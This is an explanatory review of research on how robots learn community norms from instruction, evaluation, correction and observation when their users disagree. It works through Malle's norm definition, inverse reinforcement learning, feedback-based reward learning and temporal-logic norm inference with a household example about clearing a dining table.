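# How robots learn community norms when their users disagree

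## What a community norm is, and three ways norms can conflict

Social and moral norms are the rules of behaviour that members of a community expect one another to follow, such as waiting your turn, keeping quiet in a library and leaving other people's letters alone. A robot that works among people in a home, hospital ward or office has to follow them too. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots interact, have been working out how a robot could learn these norms. One difficulty is that the people who would teach the robot often disagree. For example, two residents of the same flat can give it incompatible rules.

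Current systems handle this badly. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models (AI models that take in images as well as text) controlled a simulated household robot in 750 episodes of daily life. Every frontier model had its lowest success rate in the episodes about managing several people, especially where residents made competing requests. The result probably understates the problem, because each episode had one appropriate outcome by design, and situations in real households may not.

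### What makes something a norm

A workable definition comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle's group at Brown University. For Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, a norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community demand this of each other and in fact do it. They write it as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

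N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the deontic force ("deontic" means "concerning duty"), or how strongly people demand or forbid the action. P is the prevalence, or how much the community actually complies.

Norms differ from preferences because they have deontic force, meaning that people hold each other to them. Many coffee drinkers add milk, but nobody insists that others do the same, so Malle and colleagues count milk in coffee as a widespread preference. Queuing to order is a norm because people both do it and insist that others do. Norms differ from values because they depend on context. A norm calls for a particular action in a particular kind of situation, while a person can serve a value such as honesty or loyalty through many different actions. The prevalence condition excludes rules that everyone ignores, such as those on some office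 kitchen signs.

The definition covers both social and moral norms, which seems right for robots. *Norms* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that the two are hard to separate without first adopting a particular theory.

Norms come in at least three types. A prescription requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission leaves the choice open. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) give each type a different role in a robot's planning. Prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. A robot can act on a single prescription but not on prohibitions alone, because even a large number of them don't specify what it should do. Checking every possible action against every prohibition would also overwhelm the planner, so Malle, Bello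 and Scheutz suggest that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current context.

Deontic force comes in degrees. Malle and colleagues put it on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. Ordinary language has similar grades. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ranked "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". A robot will rarely have the exact value, so it can store an interval instead.

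Force and prevalence usually rise together, but neither determines the other. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that when a community's norms change, people sometimes still strongly demand a behaviour that most of them have stopped doing. Nearly everyone can also follow a weakly demanded norm if they benefit from following it. The paper therefore requires a norm-competent robot to estimate force and prevalence separately. The robot must also recognise which context it is in, distinguish the norm types, weigh norms against each other when they clash, and store them in an organised form. Malle and colleagues propose storing them in a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge.

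The definition depends heavily on the word "enough", but nobody has put a number on it. One dissenter hardly matters on a ward with forty staff but makes up half the community in a household of two.

### Ana, Ben and the dining table

Suppose Ana tells her home robot to clear the dining table every evening. Ben, who lives with her, tells it to leave his papers alone, and they are often on that table. Ana leaves her own papers there most evenings too.

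In the notation above, the household is the community in both cases. Ana's instruction has the context "dining table, evening", the action "clear everything away" and a fairly strong positive force, say +0.6. Ben's applies in every context and has the action "move Ben's papers" and a negative force, say −0.8. Neither is yet a norm of the household, because each is one person's demand and the other may not accept it. Ana and Ben are teachers, people whose instructions and behaviour the robot learns from, and each has given it evidence about what the household's norms might be.

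Ana and Ben disagree about whether Ben's papers should be taken off the table in the evening. Ana's words amount to a prescription and Ben's to a prohibition. They would disagree even if they had no robot. A norm conflict, by contrast, concerns what the robot can do. Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe it as a situation in which every action violates at least one norm. The robot is in that situation only if it has accepted both instructions, and only on evenings when Ben's papers are on the table. If it ignores Ben, the norm conflict disappears but the disagreement remains. Norms can also conflict when people agree on them. For example, most people accept both that one should not lie and that one should save a life, but sometimes a person can't do both.

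A method that resolves one kind of conflict well can work poorly for the other. Within a single agreed set of norms, it makes sense to let the stronger norm win, as when someone lies to save a life. Under the same rule, Ben would win over Ana because −0.8 is further from zero than +0.6, but he may simply have put his demand more forcefully.

This is the conflict between users, who sometimes disagree less than it seems. Ana may have been thinking of plates and never considered Ben's tax return. Malle, Bello and Scheutz observe that spoken instructions always leave both the context and the action underspecified, so asking Ana what she meant might resolve the conflict. If she says she meant the papers too, she and Ben do disagree.

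A conflict between contexts can arise even when everyone agrees. Suppose Ben is happy to have his papers moved before dinner on a Friday, but on Sunday evenings he does the household accounts at the table, and Ana thinks he should be left in peace. A robot that identifies both situations only as "evening" will learn contradictory norms, even though Ben and Ana agree. Malle and colleagues describe a nursing robot that learns to be quiet in a patient's room, then learns that it should answer a patient's question there and announce itself when it delivers medication. They call such contradictions superficial because the robot can resolve them all by recognising variants of a context. With a more detailed description of the situation, the robot can follow both norms without anyone having to compromise.

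Ana tells the robot that the table should be clear, but she leaves her own papers on it. Her stated norm is therefore a clear table, while her revealed norm, the one an observer would infer from her behaviour, is that papers may stay. Her behaviour fits three explanations: she does not really care about the table, she cares but is untidy, or she regards clearing up as the robot's job, in which case she has broken no norm.

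Gaps of this kind are common among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts LaPiere's 1934 report of widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States alongside the tolerant behaviour he witnessed. The entry warns against equating norms with observable behaviour or with beliefs about what one ought to do. It also distinguishes a person's own view of what people ought to do from their belief about what *others* think people ought to do, and notes that often only the latter affects behaviour. Ana might leave her papers out because she assumes that Ben does not mind. A robot would miss this if it only watched her or only asked her what she thinks is right.

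### Rewards, policies and learning by watching

Many algorithms for learning and following norms use the Markov decision process (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026) describe its parts in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An MDP has a set of states that the world can be in and a set of actions. Each action in each state has a probability of leading to each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to how good that action is there. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, or for the probability of taking each one. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the largest expected total of discounted rewards.

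The dining table is a small example with three states: plates and papers on the table, papers only, and a bare table. The robot can take the plates in the first state for a reward of 2, and the papers in the second for a reward of 3. It can also stop at any point for a reward of 0. Every action succeeds, and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking the plates and then the papers gives a total discounted reward of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, whereas stopping after the plates gives 2. The best policy is therefore to clear the table, as Ana asked.

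We can add Ben's prohibition as a penalty of 4 for moving his papers. The second step is then worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the whole sequence earns 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.1, so the best policy is to take the plates and stop. With a penalty of 2, the sequence would earn 2.9 and Ana would get her way. The room and the robot's abilities are the same in both cases, so whoever picks the size of the penalty decides between Ana and Ben, possibly without noticing.

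Using a reward function for norms in this way is an established approach. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, for instance, treats a whole set of context-specific norms as a single reward function. Malle and colleagues have reservations about plain MDPs. In their account, a strict MDP robot values an action only for the change of state it causes, so the end justifies the means, while people care whether the robot delivers bad news politely or bluntly even if the news arrives either way. Rawat and Rust's definition of reward weakens this objection, because it covers actions as well as states and so can penalise bluntness directly. The remaining practical worry is that someone has to supply the numbers, on a scale that makes politeness comparable with minutes or battery charge.

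A robot can infer the numbers from people's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, instead starts from observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and works out a reward function that would explain it. Suppose the robot watches Ben for a month, and every evening he takes the plates and leaves the papers. If Ben is maximising some reward, moving the papers cannot be worth more than zero to him, but he would behave the same way whether it was worth −1 or −100. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since every policy is then equally good. Many reward functions can therefore explain the same behaviour, an identification problem that Rawat and Rust describe as a basic challenge for the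 whole field.

Norms pose a further problem, since Ben may leave the papers because the household has a norm about them or because he is tired. Malle, Bello and Scheutz argue that IRL, unless researchers enrich it, cannot separate actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community, or recognise norms that hold for some people and not for others. After watching a classroom, an IRL system would infer that the teacher is breaking the rules that the students follow. They also note that a system that has learned only how to behave has no explicit norms, so it cannot identify a conflict between them. This seems their most serious objection where users disagree, because a robot that has merged Ana's and Ben's demands into a single number can act on the result but cannot tell either of them whose demand it set aside.

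### Why nobody can write all the norms down first

Given these problems with learning, a manufacturer might prefer to install the norms at the factory. One obstacle is the number of possible norms. Malle and colleagues picture a robot's norms as a cube, with contexts along one side, actions along another and deontic force along the third. Twelve broad contexts with ten variants each and two hundred actions would give 24,000 pairs of context and action to consider. Most would stay blank because most actions are irrelevant in most contexts. Knowing which ones to fill in for a particular household is perhaps the harder problem.

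People list largely different prescriptions for different everyday scenes, so a list made for one room transfers poorly to another. Norms also vary between groups. Kim and colleagues note that they can be specific to a country, a community or a single family, and a robot's manufacturer would not know about Ben's Sunday accounts. Even people who share a norm can interpret it differently. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) reports a study in which people chose the object that a robot should use or hand over, for tasks such as fetching a spatula in a kitchen where the norm is to cook with clean tools. Most participants chose the same object under some norms, but their choices varied a good deal under others.

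Norms also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking in public without asking, which went from unremarkable to unacceptable. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) lists continuous updating as one of the basic properties of the human norm system. Robots face similar problems beyond norms. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) says that autonomous robots inevitably meet new situations that designers cannot fully specify. It adds that reward functions are hard to write by hand and that a robot can exploit a badly written one in ways nobody wanted.

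Observation alone will not fill the gap. Malle, Bello and Scheutz go through four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms, and each has holes:

- **Explicit instruction** is the most direct, but people rarely state their norms aloud.
- **Patterns of behaviour** show prescriptions fairly well and prohibitions hardly at all, since a person who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible.
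- **Consequences** help to tell norms from desires. At the beach, people queue for ice cream and then eat it. Queuing costs them something and benefits others, which suggests a norm, while eating the ice cream is just what they want. The algorithms available in 2019 could not use this sort of clue.
- **Approval and disapproval** are informative when they occur, but nobody praises a person for standing in line, and disapproval requires that someone first break the norm.

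Malle and colleagues propose a hybrid approach. Designers give the robot a starting set of norms, drawn from research on the community where it will work, and the robot then revises that set through instruction, observation, feedback and requests for advice. They call the starting set a Starting Norm Base. For a nursing robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved.

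Part of the 2019 case for the hybrid is out of date. Malle, Bello and Scheutz thought then that it was beyond machines to recognise who is doing what, in which role and in which room, but the models that Kim and colleagues tested now run a simulated household from camera views and remembered conversations. Even with better perception, a robot still depends on the people it lives with to learn what Ana and Ben want done with the papers. Malle, Bello and Scheutz accept that some of those people will teach badly, or even try to corrupt the robot, and they trust the rest of the community to make up for it. That is a reasonable hope on a ward with forty people, but if Ana or Ben teaches the robot badly, only the other can make up for it.

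## Teaching a robot norms by instruction, evaluation and correction

People who live with a robot can teach it in at least three ways. They can instruct it by naming the action it should take, evaluate it by judging an action it has taken or proposed, or correct it by stepping in while it is moving. Most learning algorithms accept only one type of feedback, or treat differences in how people give it as random noise. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) describes both practices and warns that they may discard valuable information. More information can be lost when a robot has two teachers, because a difference in their feedback may be its only sign that they disagree.

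### How people teach when they can choose

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle asked people to teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Participants could either instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% of them used both methods. They switched between the two depending on the task's difficulty, the robot's latest action and its progress. Their conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), adds the teacher's emerging trust in the robot to these triggers. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), report that Chi and Malle's earlier *Instruct or Evaluate* (2022) also found that most people combined the two methods.

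The set-up resembles the Norm-Learning Game that Malle and colleagues proposed in 2020. The teacher puts the robot in a context, such as the front desk of a ward, where it is asked to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes an action and the teacher responds. Malle and colleagues list three mistakes the teacher may need to correct. The robot may have misidentified the context, it may lack a norm that applies there, or it may give a norm the wrong deontic force, for example by walking through an open door before announcing itself. Because the game takes place in a simulation, the robot can also propose forbidden actions without harming anyone. This gives teachers a reason to state prohibitions, which they are otherwise less likely to teach than prescriptions.

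A robot that accepts only instructions would ignore part of what nearly every teacher tries to tell it. Teachers' switching between methods is harder to deal with, because it depends on how well each teacher thinks the robot is doing. When the robot leaves Ben's papers on the table, Ben will think it has learned, but Ana will disagree.

Teaching a robot also makes people more patient with its mistakes. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned participants either to teach a virtual robot interactively or only to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from frequent mistakes to almost none. The teachers' trust held up better during the early mistakes, and they came to trust the robot more on additional tasks. They also took more credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly, but the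 experimenters controlled how it performed. If Ana teaches the robot while Ben only watches, she may come to trust it more than he does, regardless of what it has learned.

### Turning feedback into a reward function

Hsiung and colleagues, a group that includes Chi and Malle, wrote an algorithm that accepts both instruction and evaluation. The robot keeps an estimate of a reward function, R(φ(s); w). Here φ(s) describes a state s by its features, such as the type of room, and w is a list of adjustable weights that fix how much reward each feature brings. Learning is a loop:

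1. The robot solves its Markov decision process using the current reward estimate. This gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and then carrying on.
2. It turns these values into a policy with the softmax rule, π(a|s) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,b), where the sum runs over all available actions b. Actions with higher values get higher probabilities, but no action gets zero.
3. It acts, and the teacher responds.
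4. It adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, and goes back to step 1.

The loss depends on the type of feedback. If the teacher names an action a_f, the loss is −log π(a_f|s), which shrinks as that action becomes more probable. If the teacher gives a score f to an action a that the robot took, the loss is −f log π(a|s). Minimizing it makes the action more probable when the score is positive and less probable when it is negative. The score can be any real number, so a teacher can express how strongly they approve or disapprove.

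An instruction has the same form as a score of +1 for an action the robot may not have tried. A negative score carries less information when the robot has many actions to choose from, because it does not indicate which alternative would have been right.

By estimating rewards instead of adjusting its action probabilities directly, the robot can apply one piece of feedback to many states. If a teacher steers the robot away from one prohibited room, the robot lowers the weight for that type of room and changes its plans wherever such a room lies ahead.

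As an example of an update, suppose the plates are gone from the dining table and the robot can either take Ben's papers or leave them. The result is a bare table if it takes them and a table with papers if it doesn't. Each outcome has one weight, w_bare or w_papers, and both start at 0. If the task ends there, the value of each action is the weight of its outcome, so π(take) = e^0 / (e^0 + e^0) = 0.5.

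Now Ana instructs the robot to take the papers. The loss is −log π(take). It falls at a rate of 1 − π(take) = 0.5 as w_bare increases and rises at that same rate as w_papers increases. With a step size of 1, w_bare becomes 0.5 and w_papers becomes −0.5, so π(take) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.73.

The robot takes the papers, and Ben scores this −1. The loss is now +log π(take), and its slope is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so each weight moves back by 0.27. If Ben had scored it −2, each weight would have moved back by 0.54.

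| Step | w_bare | w_papers | π(take) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ana instructs the robot to take the papers | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| Ben then gives −1 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.61 |
| Or Ben gives −2 instead | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The update does not include the teacher's identity, so the robot treats Ana and Ben as if they were one person who keeps changing their mind. If both only give instructions, the best-fitting probability for each action is the share of instructions that call for it. Twenty instructions from Ana to take the papers and ten from Ben to leave them give π(take) = 2/3. If the robot then always picks its most probable action, it takes the papers every evening, against Ben's wishes, because he gave fewer instructions.

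With scores, the outcome depends on how each person uses the scale. Suppose Ana repeats her instruction every evening, and Ben gives −1 when the robot takes the papers and +1 when it leaves them. With small learning steps, the robot ends up taking the papers on half of all evenings. If Ben uses −2 and +2, it takes them on a quarter. If he gives −1 when it takes them and no score when it leaves them, the policy drifts towards taking them every time. The robot would therefore favour a housemate over a mild-mannered person who rarely gives praise, even if the housemate held the opposite view no more strongly.

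### The test with simulated teachers

Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated 5-by-10 grid of coloured cells. The robot had to reach a cell of the goal colour while avoiding prohibited colours, which stood for rooms it should not enter. It had to learn the value of each of five colours. Computer programs acted as the teachers, and the researchers averaged each result over 50 runs with different random seeds. To measure what the robot had learned, they started it from each of the 50 cells and let it follow its most probable actions. They recorded the number of norm violations and the share of starting cells from which it reached the goal.

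Some simulated teachers always named the best action. Others scored the robot's actions, and the results depended heavily on the scoring rule. One teacher scored each action by its "advantage", which is how much better it is than the average of what the robot might have done in that cell. This teacher looked far ahead, based its judgment on the robot's current policy, and converted the result to a whole number between −2 and 2. Under this teacher, robots that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms. Robots that heavily discounted future rewards broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal.

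A simpler rule worked better. The teacher ranked only the latest action, assumed the robot would behave perfectly from then on, and added a penalty for an immediate violation. With this teacher, far-sighted robots reached the goal, and violations stayed low however far ahead the robot planned. Hsiung and colleagues' explanation is that the robot treats every score as a judgment of its last action, so it misinterprets scores that also reflect what it might do later.

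They then combined instruction with the simpler scoring rule, choosing between them at random at each step. The robot tended to commit fewer violations with more instruction and to reach the goal more often with more evaluation. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation looked like the best compromise, but the proportions made only a modest difference. It matters more that the robot can learn from a mixture. The 70% figure comes from one small grid, so we can't infer much from it about how Ana should divide her efforts.

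It is also unclear how well the simpler scoring rule represents people. Real teachers seem to judge a learner partly by its current ability. Hsiung and colleagues cite evidence of this from MacGlashan and colleagues' work on COACH, an earlier algorithm for learning from human scores, and Chi and Malle's participants changed their methods as the robot progressed. In the grid test, the scoring teachers who took the robot's current policy into account also looked far ahead, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two properties. If human scores depend on progress, the algorithm could misinterpret even a single teacher's scores. Ana might praise the robot for clearing half the table in its first week and scold it for the same thing in its fourth, and the algorithm could not distinguish her rising standards from a disagreement with Ben.

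A follow-up by the same group, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, let teachers give feedback about which rooms were acceptable to pass through, as well as how to move within a room. The robot learned faster and performed better. Feedback at this level also seems better suited to disagreements between users. Ana and Ben have no disagreement about how the robot should move its arm, and the one question on which they differ would be hard to find in a record of thousands of small movements.

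### Teaching norms in sentences

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns norms from English sentences. The system parses each sentence and fills in a "norm frame" with slots for the behaviour, context, evaluation and prevalence. It evaluates a behaviour as obligatory if the sentence uses "should", "must" or a plain command, optional if it uses "can" or "may", and impermissible if it uses "should not" or "do not". "People often cry at funerals" fills the slots for behaviour, context and prevalence, but leaves the evaluation empty.

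The system can learn both that people should not steal and that they sometimes do, because it treats evaluation and prevalence separately. Olson and Forbus drop Malle and colleagues' prevalence condition as too optimistic, since people can continue to condemn cheating even when it is common.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that taught a norm and 135 that did not, such as lines from simplified Wikipedia articles. The system built a norm frame for all 100 and wrongly built one for four of the others. After training, it correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had been taught. This does not show that it can handle disagreement, because where two sentences conflicted, Olson and Forbus wrote a question whose answer was broad enough to cover both. For example, the system was told both that you "should" and that you "can" eat in the kitchen, and the expected answer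 was "permissible".

In a worked example of a sharper conflict, a bus driver tells the system that it may eat on the bus, two friends tell it not to, a stranger tells it that it should, and a sign on the bus permits eating. The system gives each source the same weight of 0.9, leaves 0.1 for doubt, and combines them with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method that represents belief as an interval. It ends with almost equal belief, between 0.47 and 0.48, that eating on the bus is optional and that it is impermissible. This is more useful than an average, because the system can report that the evidence is split. But the equal weights give the bus company's driver no more authority than a stranger.

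If Ana tells this system that it should move Ben's papers and Ben tells it that it should not, each view gets an interval from about 0.47 to 0.53. The system accepts a norm only when the midpoint of its interval reaches 0.9, so it accepts neither. If Ana then repeats herself once, the interval for her view rises to between 0.91 and 0.92 and the system accepts it. This happens because the combination rule treats her second remark as evidence from an independent source. The system records who said each sentence, so a designer could count Ana only once, but the published rule does not.

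Olson and Forbus are more concerned about people who teach a robot bad norms, such as racial stereotypes or outdated ideas about gender. They acknowledge that their system cannot criticise what it learns. If enough people endorse something harmful, the system will accept it. They argue that what a community happens to do is a weak justification for a moral belief, and that the robot needs some other grounding.

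*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023) gives the system fixed moral prohibitions and rules for reasoning from them. The system was tested with a questionnaire, adapted from research on moral development, that checks whether someone can still reach moral conclusions when others testify to the opposite. It evaluated moral situations correctly despite hostile training, and it could still learn ordinary conventions. This protects against a teacher who tries to persuade the robot that hurting people is fine. It doesn't help settle Ana and Ben's disagreement, since neither wants anything immoral. The designer must also decide which questions are moral and which are conventional, and users may disagree about that too. Ben might see moving his papers as a violation of his privacy, while Ana sees it as tidying.

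### What people's corrections reveal

A person can also correct a robot by taking hold of its arm. This is less work for the teacher, who only has to act when something is going wrong. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three assumptions usually built into algorithms that learn from corrections: people step in only when the robot is about to make a significant mistake, they can tell when this is about to happen, and they trade precision against physical effort.

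Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the hole of the same colour. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed plan. For half of the participants, the plan led to the correct hole in 75% of trials, and for the other half, in 25%. The robot's movements were of three kinds. Predictable movements took a short, efficient path, legible ones exaggerated the direction of travel so that an observer could guess the target early, and illegible ones first headed towards the wrong targets.

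People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. When the movements were legible, they stepped in with 16% of the competent robot's path still to go, but with only 4% of the incompetent robot's path left. The difference was similar when the movements were predictable. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a competent robot and wait longer before correcting it. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, the timing of a correction doesn't directly measure how serious the robot's mistake was.

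The second assumption also failed. Participants overlooked 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. They needlessly corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's successes and 9.8% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues also report the share of uncorrected trials that were failures, but those figures are inconsistent with these rates. The last row of the table gives values recalculated from the two rates and the number of failures in the study design.

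| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, recalculated | about 26% | about 1% |

The incompetent robot was going to fail in 48 of 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures and left nearly all of its 16 successes alone, about 5 of the 21 uncorrected trials would be failures, far more than 4.1%. Swapping the two robots' labels throughout the table would remove most of the discrepancy, but it would also reverse the finding, which would then match what Wang and colleagues originally predicted. A labelling error is only one possible explanation, but the direction of the effect is uncertain until someone checks the data. Under either labelling, people's mistakes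 depend on how competent the robot is, so an algorithm should not interpret a lack of correction the same way for every robot.

The results gave somewhat more support to the assumption about effort. More forceful corrections tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak, and it was weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. Legible movement did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether the robot would succeed, although with only ten people in each of the six conditions, the study could easily have missed an improvement. The analyses of timing and effort also treated each participant's repeated trials as independent, which probably makes their results look more certain than they are.

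Silence was an unreliable sign of approval in this experiment, even though everyone agreed where the red square belonged. It is less reliable in a home, where people may disagree. When the robot clears Ben's papers and nobody stops it, Ana may be pleased, Ben may be out, or Ben may be waiting to see what the clumsy robot does. If he pulls its arm back, he may be teaching it that the papers are his, not just where its arm should go. A robot that treats each correction as a better path for the same task, and each uncorrected movement as approval, will tend to learn the preferences of whoever is in the room most often and reacts fastest.

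### Keeping track of who taught what

Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not solve the problem of disagreement, which they describe as a fundamental challenge for robots that learn norms, because norms generally require agreement and people often disagree. They suggest that the robot might ask people to clarify or resolve the disagreement themselves. Malle and colleagues similarly suggest that the robot in the Norm-Learning Game could look for patterns in the feedback from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask about them. People might then notice contradictions in their own norms and discuss them.

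To ask a useful question, the robot needs to know whether inconsistent instructions came from two people or one. The algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues stores past instructions as pairs of a state and an action. Adding the teacher's name would let the robot fit one reward function to Ana's feedback and another to Ben's. It could then compare the best actions under each function. Comparing the functions' weights would be misleading, since different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Taking the plates would be best under both functions, but the best action for the papers would differ, so the robot would know to ask about the papers. Each fit would use only one person's feedback. That is workable with two residents, but on a ward with forty staff the robot might have only a handful of remarks from each.

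Later work from Olson and Forbus's group does record who holds each norm. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) define a norm as one agent's attitude towards a behaviour in a context, and include the agent in its formal representation, as in "Leo believes cooking in the morning is impermissible." In Malle's terms, this is only one person's demand. Olson's dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), treats three problems separately: working out what one person believes from what they say, what a population believes from what its members say, and which of those norms a robot can safely adopt. A robot built this way could represent both Ana's and Ben's views accurately before deciding how to act.

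Asking may not be enough, because Ana and Ben may both stand by what they said. The robot would then need another way to decide what to do with the papers that evening.

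## Learning norms from what people do, and when it departs from what they say

If Ana and Ben both stand by what they said, the robot can still watch what they do. This requires no effort from them and can reveal norms that neither has thought to state. The robot then has to infer a rule from their behaviour, and that rule may contradict what they told it.

### From a record of behaviour to a rule

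*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses the same input as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), recorded sequences of states and actions, but its method returns a written rule instead of a reward function. Kasenberg and Scheutz later called this norm inference.

The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

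- **Always p** means that p is true now and at every later step.
- **Eventually p** means that p is true now or at some later step. A person who finally moves their papers in March has satisfied "eventually the papers are away".
- **p until q** means that q will happen at some point and that p holds up to then. Ben's Sunday rule might be "the papers stay until the accounts are finished".

The operators combine, so a formula can express "always, if Ben has started the accounts, the papers stay until he finishes".

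Each candidate rule gets two scores. One is its length in symbols, where shorter is better. The other depends on the violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from the record for the rest to obey the rule. Later steps count for less, as in a Markov decision process. Kasenberg and Scheutz rejected a yes-or-no test because it could not distinguish someone who almost always obeys a rule from someone who never does.

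The method then subtracts the violation cost of random behaviour in the same environment:

score = Viol(observed behaviour) − Viol(random behaviour)

A good rule has a very negative score, meaning that the person obeys it far better than they would by chance. Without the subtraction, rules that nobody can break would score best.

Suppose the robot watches Ana for ten evenings. She puts the plates away every time but her papers only once. A random agent would flip one coin for the plates and another for the papers. To keep the arithmetic simple, each evening is one step, there is no discounting, and the record stops after ten evenings.

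| Candidate rule | Symbols | Evenings Ana breaks it | Evenings a random agent breaks it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always papers away | 2 | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Always plates away | 2 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Always papers not away | 3 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Always (plates away and papers not away) | 5 | 1 | 7.5 | −6.5 |

The method keeps every rule that no other rule beats on both scores. Here it keeps "always plates away", which is short, and the last rule in the table, which fits better. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice between such rules to the designer. A designer who cares most about fit would give the robot a rule that papers must stay on the table. Ana told it the opposite, and her rule has the worst score of the five.

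The method also assumes that everyone the robot watches has the same objectives. Suppose Ana had followed her own stated rule and moved the papers on her ten evenings, while Ben left them on his. "Always papers away" and "always papers not away" would each fail ten times, exactly as often as if people acted at random, so both would score 0. The robot would mistake an even disagreement for the absence of a norm. It could avoid this mistake if its vocabulary included who was clearing the table, because it could then find a longer rule that treats Ana and Ben differently.

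Real problems have far too many possible formulas to list in a table. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead searched with genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, keeps the better ones, and recombines and mutates their parts. They ran the search 20 times in each of two small simulated worlds.

In the first case, the demonstrator tried at every step to be in a "good" state, but its attempts worked only 1% of the time. When Kasenberg and Scheutz scored rules by the states the demonstrator reached, most runs returned only a rule that nothing could satisfy. When they scored rules by the actions it chose, all 20 runs returned the right rule. A robot in a home would need to score rules by actions, since people often try to follow a norm and fail.

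In the second world, a vacuuming robot with a small battery followed the rule "always keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The search never recovered this rule, and every run instead returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the first describes the behaviour better than the true rule, because it is shorter and produces the same behaviour. That is fair as a description, but the two rules would impose different duties on someone who preferred to use a broom. Observing behaviour can therefore fail to identify a written rule, just as it can fail to identify a reward function.

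The method is also slow. With only 77 states and three identical ten-step demonstrations, the action-based search took about nine hours on average.

### Rules against rewards

Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could describe the goal in both of their worlds, and that IRL would probably find it faster. They argue against relying on IRL alone because ordinary reward functions struggle with norms that span time, and because people find reward functions hard to understand and correct. By contrast, Ana could read the rule in the last row of the table and strike out the half about papers.

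Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the second claim with a simulated care robot. The robot was supposed to give care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient gave consent with probability 0.1, withdrew it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sent no signal. An IRL system watched 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and then acted on its own. In each of 500 trials, it took the wrong action on between 30% and 70% of steps, about as often as a robot that ignored the patient would.

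Kasenberg and colleagues explain that a standard reward function depends only on what is happening now, and at most steps nothing in the current state records what the patient last asked for. But the state in this simulation did include whether the robot had given care at the previous step, so a robot could obey the norm by repeating its last action unless the patient had just signalled. A reward for doing so needs only the current state and action. The IRL system apparently failed to learn this rule because it attached rewards only to states. The robot's actions had no effect on the patient's random signals, so such rewards make the same action best in every state. The experiment therefore shows a limit of one simple form of IRL. The broader argument still applies when nothing in the state preserves the patient's last request, for instance if the robot had to leave the patient and come back.

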